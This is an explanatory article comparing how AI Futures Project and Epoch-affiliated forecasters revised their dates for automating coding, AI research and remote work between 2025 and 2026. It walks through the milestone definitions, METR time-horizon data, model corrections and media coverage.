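# How forecasts of remote-work automation changed between 2025 and 2026: the AI Futures Project and Epoch-affiliated researchers

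## The two groups and what they forecast

Even people who study the question for a living differ by decades in their forecasts of when AI will be able to do all the work that people do through a computer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and become much better than the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 26 April 2025) gives a median of about twenty years until AI fully automates remote work, or around 2045. Erdil adds that most people would consider even that forecast aggressive.

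The contrast is a little unfair, because the scenario and the median concern different achievements. But Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil had answered the same question in November 2023, in a dialogue called *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median for how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI researcher, said 4 years. Erdil, at the research group Epoch AI, said 40, and Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy said 13. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts therefore differed by a factor of ten well before the scenario.

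### The forecasters

Kokotajlo left OpenAI and became the lead author of *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project, which published it. He had written an earlier AI scenario in August 2021. Eli Lifland, his main co-forecaster, co-founded AI Digest and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the overall vision was Kokotajlo's, and that he himself wrote the first draft in early 2024 and later concentrated on forecasting when each capability would arrive. Brendan Halstead co-wrote the group's forecast updates of April, August and November 2026, but was not one of the scenario's five authors.

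The second group is three people, Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. All three worked at Epoch AI, which measures how capable AI models are and which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Fortune). On 17 April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a company to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*). Erdil's essay appeared in Epoch's newsletter nine days later. Its twenty-year figure was therefore published under Epoch's name, but it was Erdil's personal estimate, and Erdil was already leaving Epoch.

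Their employer changed again in 2026. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* reported that Google was in talks in August to hire some of Mechanize's staff. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the hire by 12 September and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also introduced Erdil as a Google DeepMind researcher in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* on 27 November.

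Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu disagree with one another, so there is no single "Epoch forecast". In a conversation recorded around the spring of 2025, Erdil and Barnett said their views were roughly the two extremes of opinion inside Epoch. They estimated when economic growth would first exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Besiroglu was closer to Erdil. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025 about AI that could do "literally everything" a person can do remotely, Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu took five years or 20% off that, which gives about 2040.

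Talking to Barnett, Erdil estimated "maybe 30 years" until AI could do any job a person could in principle do remotely, compared with twenty in the essay. The wording hardly explains the gap, since the answer to Patel also covered everything people can do remotely. Either Erdil changed the estimate in a short time or, more likely, never meant the spoken figure to be precise. The essay's figure is the fairer baseline because Erdil argued for it in writing.

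Forecasts also vary somewhat within the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo and Lifland write their updates together but publish separate medians, and Kokotajlo's are earlier.

### What each milestone covers

Most of the AI Futures Project's milestones concern jobs inside AI companies. Erdil's concerns everyone who works at a computer.

The milestone that the AI Futures Project has followed most closely is the Automated Coder (AC). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could have this preference and still get useful work from its engineers, so AC can arrive while they are still employed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes AC as "full automation of coding", which is stronger than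 the definition requires. The original *AI 2027* forecast used a different coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC), which is somewhat more demanding than AC.

AI research includes software engineering, but also deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers all of this work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

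Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a far broader milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean TED-AI. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were also describing TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. This is close to Erdil's milestone, the full automation of remote work, which requires AI that can do everything a person can do in a job done entirely through a computer.

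TED-AI and full automation of remote work still differ in two ways, one making TED-AI harder to reach and the other making it easier. TED-AI sets a higher standard of skill, since most remote workers are not among the top experts in their field. An AI with the skills of an ordinary employee in every remote occupation would meet Erdil's milestone but fall short of TED-AI. However, TED-AI requires that skill only on "virtually all" tasks, and a job can depend on the few that remain. An AI that was better than the best experts at nearly everything but couldn't keep a project on track for months might satisfy a generous reading of TED-AI and still fall short of Erdil's milestone.

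Suppose an accountant who works from home reconciles ledgers, chases clients for missing receipts, decides how to treat an odd expense and talks a worried client through a letter from the tax office. The table orders the milestones by how much of that job each one covers.

| Milestone | Work the AI must be able to do | Share of the accountant's job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Software engineering at an AI company | None |
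| Superhuman Coder (SC) | The same work, to a somewhat higher standard | None |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research, including the choice of experiments | None |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at the level of top experts | Virtually all |
| Full automation of remote work | Everything in any job that runs through a computer | All |

The order would look different for a remote software engineer, because AC already covers much of the engineer's working day. The accountant could still be doing the whole job after all the coding and research milestones are reached. Accounting software might improve quickly, but the definitions don't require an AI that can handle the client with the tax letter.

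Kokotajlo and Lifland care about those milestones because they expect an AI that can do AI research to produce, fairly soon, an AI that can do the rest. SAR's definition does not include that prediction, which Erdil disputes. In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said his main difference with Kokotajlo was how much each believes in a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A date for SAR is a rough guide to the accountant's future only for someone who expects such a singularity.

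The accountant could still be at work after TED-AI, or after full automation of remote work, but for a different reason. An AI may be able to do a job without being used to do it.

### Being able to do a job, and doing it

Forecasters call the first of these capability and the second deployment. A capability forecast gives the date when some AI could do the work, and a deployment forecast gives the date when employers use it for that work. The deployment date depends on price, law, habit and whether clients will accept the change. The accountant's clients might want a human name on the accounts for years after an AI could prepare them.

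All five milestones in the table are about capability. AC and SAR are worded in terms of hiring and firing, but they describe what a company would prefer if it had to choose and are not predictions of layoffs.

The distinction can move a forecast by years. In the conversation with Erdil, Barnett estimated that the capabilities needed for economic growth of 30% a year were 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps sooner. But Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would produce such growth, and so gave a median at least five years later for the growth itself, at 20 years or slightly more.

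Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes the same distinction for one person's job. It gives dates by which an AI might complete particular parts of the author's work well enough that the author would want to use the result. It warns readers not to take these as dates for losing the job.

A job also involves more than its best-known task. In the April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil gave the example of travel agents, who people imagine book flights and hotels all day, although booking takes up only a small part of their time. Similarly, an AI that reconciles ledgers flawlessly can do one of an accountant's tasks.

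### The most likely year and the median

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what its authors believed. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note on 22 November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, when they published. They said their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later.

A forecast's mode and median can fall in different years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year is only 30%. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2029, which is the median.

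Forecasts of AI tend to have this lopsided shape because a milestone can come only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. The AI Futures Project gave another reason for the long tail in a reply to a reader on its blog. Its forecasters expect growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow over time.

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the burst of AI self-improvement at the centre of the story, slipped from 2027 to 2028 between the start of the project in summer 2024 and publication in April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, the co-author who writes that blog, suggested reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that roughly four in five of the futures the team considered would be slower.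 The team kept 2027 as the scenario's date partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because, as Lifland told Filan, changing the dates would have required a lot of rewriting.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are best compared by their medians. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028, compared with 2045 for Erdil. The comparison is inexact because Kokotajlo's date is for an intelligence explosion, while Erdil's is for the automation of remote work.

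A median can be a model's direct output or a forecaster's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts that output for whatever the model leaves out. The adjustment can be intuitive. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, explaining why Kokotajlo expected AC sooner, guessed that the biggest cause outside the model's explicit settings was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. Some forecasts are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, they assumed that nobody would substantially and deliberately slow AI development.

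### The measures behind the dates

Nobody can observe "progress towards AC" directly, so the forecasters extrapolate from things they can measure. Four measures recur.

**Time horizon** is a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because models are less reliable on longer tasks. In April 2025 Patel described the horizon as doubling every seven months. The measurements that the AI Futures Project uses come from coding tasks, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as chasing clients for receipts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to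 AC, or whether any finite one does.

**Uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. At 1x it makes no difference, and at 2x the work gets done twice as fast. To forecast AC, the same August 2026 update estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles. Subtracting one isolates the AI's contribution, so an uplift of 1.5x becomes 2x after one doubling, then 3x, then 5x. AI progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on labour, so speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires much more AI assistance than making a company's engineers 1.7x as productive.

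**Effective compute** is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. *AI 2027* lists about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations for training GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which is about 67 times as many. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient, for example, effective compute would have grown about 200 times. In the AI Futures Project's model, AC arrives at a certain level of effective compute, and the model calculates when AI companies will reach it. Time horizon and uplift are alternative ways to determine that level.

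The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. A combined score lets forecasters compare models released years apart, when the older model fails all the hard tests and the newer one has mastered the easy ones. The ECI does not convert scores into effects on jobs. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made their own conversion by estimating how much extra uplift in software research each additional ECI point brings. They thus used an Epoch index to support a forecast with a far shorter timeline than Erdil's.

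## The AI Futures Project moves its dates later in 2025

When *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project already had a model for turning METR's time horizons into dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used it to estimate when the leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder (SC). The company would reach that point once it could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it had research engineers, with each agent coding thirty times as fast as the best engineer. All the dates assumed that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption would interfere.

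### The original timelines model

The model came in two versions, and the simpler one extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and doubles that horizon about every 4.5 months. This doubling time was a compromise between the 7 months METR had found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it had found from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic then had to guess what horizon an SC would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work. Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tasks and the people it timed were a much easier standard than real projects and top engineers.

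The date also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is about six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential (faster than exponential) growth, it is about three years. Lifland gave each of these two shapes a 45% chance and a slowing trend 10%. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI internally than they have released.

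Lifland put more weight on the other version, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. A fitted curve for AI performance on these tasks reached the level of the best humans during 2026, although Lifland's own 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The model then adds time for each gap between a top score on RE-Bench and the actual job.

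| Gap between the benchmark and the job | Lifland's median, in months at the 2024 pace of progress |
| --- | --- |
| Handling month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 |
| Working in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 |
| Juggling several connected projects | 1.4 |
| Learning the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 |
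| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 |

These medians add up to about three and a half years. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data for the first gap and for cost and speed, but estimated the others much less rigorously. Forecasters from FutureSearch, whom they had asked for independent estimates, thought learning to work without tests would take 18 months, three times Lifland's figure.

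The last step shortens the wait in both versions by accounting for AI's help with AI research. As AI gets better, each month brings more progress than a month did in 2024. Lifland estimated that by the time SC arrived, AI would be making algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. The simulation raised the speedup gradually towards that level and applied it only to algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic counted algorithms as half of AI progress in 2024 and growing computing power as the other half.

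The forecasts for SC in April 2025 were as follows.

| Forecast of SC, April 2025 | Median | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon version, Lifland's settings | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Benchmarks and gaps version, Lifland's settings | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Lifland, all things considered | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic, all things considered | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
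| Three FutureSearch forecasters, all things considered | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo's own median for SC was 2028. Lifland's was 2030, more than a year later than the result from his preferred version of the model, because he suspected (correctly, as it turned out) that the model was missing things and because other forecasting methods pointed to later dates.

### The faster-than-exponential curve

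Lifland first corrected both versions on 7 May 2025, within five weeks of publishing them, mostly at the suggestion of a reader, Peter Johnson. The biggest change was to model diminishing returns properly, so that each further improvement in software took more research than the last. That alone moved the horizon version's median 13 months later. With the smaller changes, the median for SC went from August 2027 to February 2029 in the horizon version, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps version. The most likely single year hardly moved. In the gaps version, it went from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028.

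In June a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal argued that a forecast people might base life decisions on should have a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data, and that this one had neither. Most of the critique concerned the superexponential curve.

If the horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times are 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and their total never exceeds 45 months. In general, if the first doubling takes *t* and each one takes *d* times as long as the one before, with *d* below 1, the total approaches *t*/(1 − *d*). The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028, before counting any help from AI with the research. The formula does not include the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds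 of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

In December, the AI Futures Project replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). It answered the nanosecond example by arguing that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. The doubling speed depends on the AI's level of ability, so a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This is a fair answer, but the date still depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches infinity in 56 months when each doubling is 8% shorter than the last, and in 15 months when each is 30% shorter. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be, then working out the shrinkage those estimates implied. It was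 about 7% between horizons of hours and horizons of weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He settled on 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

The AI Futures Project also gave two arguments for expecting the curve to bend upwards. One is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The other is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, breaking up a problem and noticing mistakes. An AI that had learned to manage a one-year project might need to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might take many separate pieces of knowledge.

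Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a date. They support an upward bend in the trend at some point before AI surpasses people at every task length, but horizons could double steadily for years before the bend. Lifland expected the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, far above the 15 minutes at which the April model allowed it to start. The argument from infinity also depends on METR's definition of a task's length as the time it takes a person. If length were the number of steps instead, some tasks would always be too long for any AI.

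The group agreed with titotal that many different curves fit METR's few data points and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for a superexponential one. But the group was more convinced of the superexponential curve after the argument, and said it should have given that curve a probability above 45%.

titotal was clearly right about a bug in the model. Running the model backwards gave a history that matched neither METR's earlier measurements nor any believable account of how much AI had been helping researchers. The main cause was a mistake in how the code increased the research speedup over time. Suppose AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast today and will make them improve 8.5 times as fast at SC. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the figure halfway there to be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06 because it didn't subtract one before interpolating and add it back afterwards. The model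 therefore greatly overestimated AI's help in the years before SC, and so predicted SC about nine months too early.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. With all the corrections, the horizon version's median for SC moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May revision added 18 of those 27 months and fixing the bug added the other nine, and neither change depended on how fast AI had progressed since April.

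### "Around 2030"

In July 2025 Lifland's own median for AGI (TED-AI) moved from 2031 to 2033. Lifland attributed the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools could slow people's work down. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 by August. In November Kokotajlo wrote publicly that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario, and gave a current estimate of "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

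Many readers saw this as a retreat by the man who had predicted 2027. Newspapers covered the story in January 2026, after the group had released a new model. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical. The Guardian ran the same story under nearly the same headline, and the Independent, the Daily Mirror and Inc published their own versions.

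The AI Futures Project responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It objected mainly that journalists had compared the most likely year from April with a median from the winter, which exaggerated the change. Some articles also implied that the group had been confident of 2027, and several attributed a date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, though it was based on Lifland's settings.

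The complaint is right about the arithmetic. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by two to two and a half years since April, while a change from "2027" to the end of 2030 looks more like four. His forecast had still moved later, as he had openly said. Not all the newspapers were careless; the Irish Examiner mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had later dates.

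The group bears some of the blame for the confusion. A commenter in the discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* pointed out that the scenario's front page had a footnote about the later medians, but conceded that, as far as they remembered, it didn't give Kokotajlo's 2028. The table in *Timelines Forecast* had medians for Lifland and Jurkovic but not for Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported the old medians very prominently and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. Even in August 2026, Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely, but that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

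### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's new model, published on 31 December 2025, covers the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which replaced SC as the main coding milestone and does not have to be as fast or cheap as SC. The model projects the leading company's effective compute from its chips and research staff, then converts it into a time horizon. The forecaster can again choose a superexponential curve for this conversion. AC arrives when the horizon reaches a length the forecaster chooses. Until then, AI speeds up some of the research, which brings the next improvement sooner.

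The second stage concerns what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up experiments much faster but still has a limited number of chips to run them on, so choosing the right experiments matters more. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the company's best researcher. How long the stage takes depends on how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much the shortage of chips slows research.

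In the third stage AI does all the research, and the main question is whether progress then accelerates by itself. Suppose AI's contribution to the speed of research doubles in a year. The next doubling could take less time, because better taste makes each experiment more valuable, or more time, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. In the *AI 2027* model each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years and four months. In the new model with median settings, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if taste is the only thing improving, so progress would slow down. The group was very unsure about this number. In 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the old model. Growth in computing power also speeds up progress, so a ratio above 1 does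 not rule out a rapid takeoff.

TED-AI falls within this third stage. In its model, the AI Futures Project defines it as AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with the resources of a large technology company. Erdil's milestone would also include the remaining 5%. The group calls the step from research ability to general ability "very rough", so its dates for remote work are less certain than its dates for coding.

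Only some of the settings come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. One of the more important settings is how quickly taste improves. Nobody has a direct measure of it, so the group looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

With Lifland's settings, the model's median for AC was late 2030. He then added a year and a half, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and AI companies might run short of useful training data. His own median was therefore 2032 (mid-2032 in the December post, early 2032 in the group's later updates), with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. For TED-AI, he subtracted a year and a half from the model's output and arrived at January 2035. He thought the model made the last stages too slow because it leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

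Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for AC and December 2030 for TED-AI. His instinct was that AC could not be more than five years away and that events would look much like the scenario, but a year or two later. He kept the model's median anyway, because he thought the model was probably right and his intuition wrong. He widened the range, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

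Kokotajlo also tried his settings without the superexponential curve. With steady doubling at the long-run rate, AC came five years later, in 2034. With steady doubling about every four months, the faster pace of recent models, it came in 2030. The curve that titotal had criticised therefore still brought AC forward by up to five years in the new model, depending on which past trend one believes. Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking the recent pace was temporary, because AI companies had begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in 2024 and could not keep increasing it so quickly once it made up most of their training.

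He was uneasy about relying on time horizons at all, since AC might need an 80% horizon of one month or of a hundred years, and he would have preferred to extrapolate programmers' uplift, had good data existed. (By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had added that option to the model.)

### New observations and repairs

The AI Futures Project estimated that its modelled date for full coding automation had moved roughly three to five years later. It compared the time-horizon version of its April model with the new model, using the superhuman coder (SC) milestone and Lifland's median parameter values for both. The April model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they doubled at a steady rate. The new model gave December 2031.

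The group broke down the five-year gap. This is the closer comparison because the new model's median settings are also superexponential. About two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before SC. Part of that change reflected the diminishing returns that Johnson had raised, and part came from fixing the bug that titotal had found, so these two years overlap with the 2025 corrections. Another year came from recognising that software research needs chips for experiments as well as people. About one more year came from expecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.

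The remaining year came from new values for other settings, mainly those that govern the time horizon. AI's 80% horizon had grown more slowly since April than Lifland's old settings implied, which accounts for 0.6 years. That figure might be slightly too high, because the comparison ignores the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5, a recent Anthropic model, had done well.

So about an eighth of the shift in the model came from observing AI progress. The share would rise to two-fifths if every changed setting and every revised expectation about chips and staff counted as something learned about the world rather than a repair to the model. That seems too generous, but even then most of the shift would come from repairs.

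The two forecasters' own dates for coding moved less than the model's. Lifland's median moved about two years, from 2030 for SC in April to 2032 for AC in December. AC is a somewhat easier milestone, so the change would be a bit larger if both medians were for the same milestone. It was still well short of the model's five-year shift because he had never fully believed the early dates. In December he wrote that 2030 looked more right than the old model's date of December 2028. His median for AGI moved further. The AI Futures Project collected both men's AGI dates.

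| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI (TED-AI) | Lifland's median for AGI (TED-AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed the move to 2035 to early results from the new model. The only new observation he named for the whole year was downlift. In November Kokotajlo cited the slower pace of events, but in December he said he had moved his date later because he was mostly going with the model over his intuitions. Fixes to the model therefore seem to explain most of the change in their own views as well, and the AI Futures Project said so too. These changes were small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median had been about 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's 2060 in 2021.

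The pace of AI progress in 2025 would not by itself have justified moving the forecasts back several years. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events had been unfolding 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, a development predicted for two years after publication would arrive three to ten months late.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another group of forecasters who had overestimated 2025 gains on benchmarks. It argued that the group as a whole should not change its views much in response. But those among them who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to predict faster gains, so the error was stronger evidence against forecasts like Kokotajlo's than against later ones.

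Kokotajlo wrote on 30 December that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines. He said he planned to review his new dates in one to three months and would probably move them earlier.

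## The AI Futures Project moves its dates earlier in spring and summer 2026

Kokotajlo carried out his review in the spring and, as he had expected, moved his dates earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* of 2 April 2026, his median for the Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, the group's closest milestone to full automation of remote work, moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and around mid-2033 for Lifland. On 16 August, Lifland and colleagues moved their AC dates earlier by roughly another half-year.

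| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC | Halstead's median for AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| 16 August 2026, if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

By August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about the same as in April 2025, when they had forecast 2028 and 2030 respectively for the Superhuman Coder (SC), a somewhat harder milestone. Most of the delay in 2025 came from repairs to the model, while the changes in 2026 came mainly from new evidence and new guesses about how to interpret it.

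### Faster growth in time horizons

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave four main reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements. It had also tested new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters now thought that horizons were growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Finally, Kokotajlo, but not Lifland, lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one.

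METR (2026) released the new version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the doubling time of the 50% horizon.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time in the old version | Doubling time in Time Horizon 1.1 |
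| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this acceleration comes from the change of test. Although the models had not changed, METR's estimates on the new tasks were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but also that their difficulty is distributed slightly differently, which changes the trend.

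The forecasters' doubling times follow METR's post-2023 trend closely. Their old figure of 5.5 months, or about 167 days, almost exactly matches the trend in the old version of METR's test. Their new figures, about 122 and 137 days, are on either side of the new version's 131 days. The switch to the new test might therefore explain most of the revision, although Kokotajlo and Lifland also cited the new models, whose horizons had kept growing at the fast pace seen since 2024.

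METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the human time for the rest. Its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12.

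It was also unclear whether the fast pace would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new measurements, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the surge in reinforcement learning ended. Kokotajlo had suspected the same in December. His new doubling time of four months was still longer than the 89 days METR had measured from 2024 onwards, so he had only partly accepted the faster trend.

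Like the AI Futures Project, a forecaster who works at METR was surprised by how capable AI had become. The forecaster published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* only a month after releasing predictions for 2026, and already considered the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

### What a lower requirement is worth

Kokotajlo's lower requirement, an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three, could be met about six months sooner if the horizon doubles every four months. An AI that starts with a one-hour horizon needs about 11 doublings to reach one working year, which is about 2,000 hours, and another 1.6 doublings to reach three years, because 2^1.6 is about 3.

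The faster doubling time saves more, about 16 months. Eleven doublings take about five years at 5.5 months each, and about three years and eight months at 4 months each.

Because Kokotajlo's curve in the AI Futures Model is superexponential, skipping the last 1.6 doublings probably shortens his forecast by less than six months. Lifland's median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's, with no reported change in his requirement, which suggests that the faster doubling time caused most of the shift in both medians.

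Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This makes sense in principle, since if an AI with a horizon of some hours is more useful than he expected, AC might also require a shorter horizon than he had thought. But Opus 4.6 influenced his forecast twice, through both the trend and the requirement, and no existing test could show whether a requirement of one year or three is closer to the truth.

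As looser evidence, Kokotajlo and Lifland also mentioned that coding agents had become far more popular and that some AI company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They gave these researchers' opinions only a little weight because many others in the field expected it later.

### Two more ways to forecast the Automated Coder

The extremes that Kokotajlo had named in December, a month and a hundred years, were much further apart than one year and three. They are separated by about ten doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years at his new pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods of estimating how much effective compute AC requires, one based on revenue and one on uplift. Their overall forecast is a weighted mixture of all three, with the most weight on uplift.

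For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fits a curve relating the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reaches AC, and the model calculates when revenue will reach that level. Because the curve relates revenue to capability rather than time, the forecast changes if data-centre construction slows or if AI speeds up research.

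However, a company can also increase its revenue by raising its margins or using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, and the curve doesn't include either factor. The forecasters tried to allow for this by assuming revenue was growing fivefold to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold growth.

In its simplest form, the uplift method needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians for them were:

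- a current coding uplift of 2x
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one
- an uplift of 20x when AC arrives.

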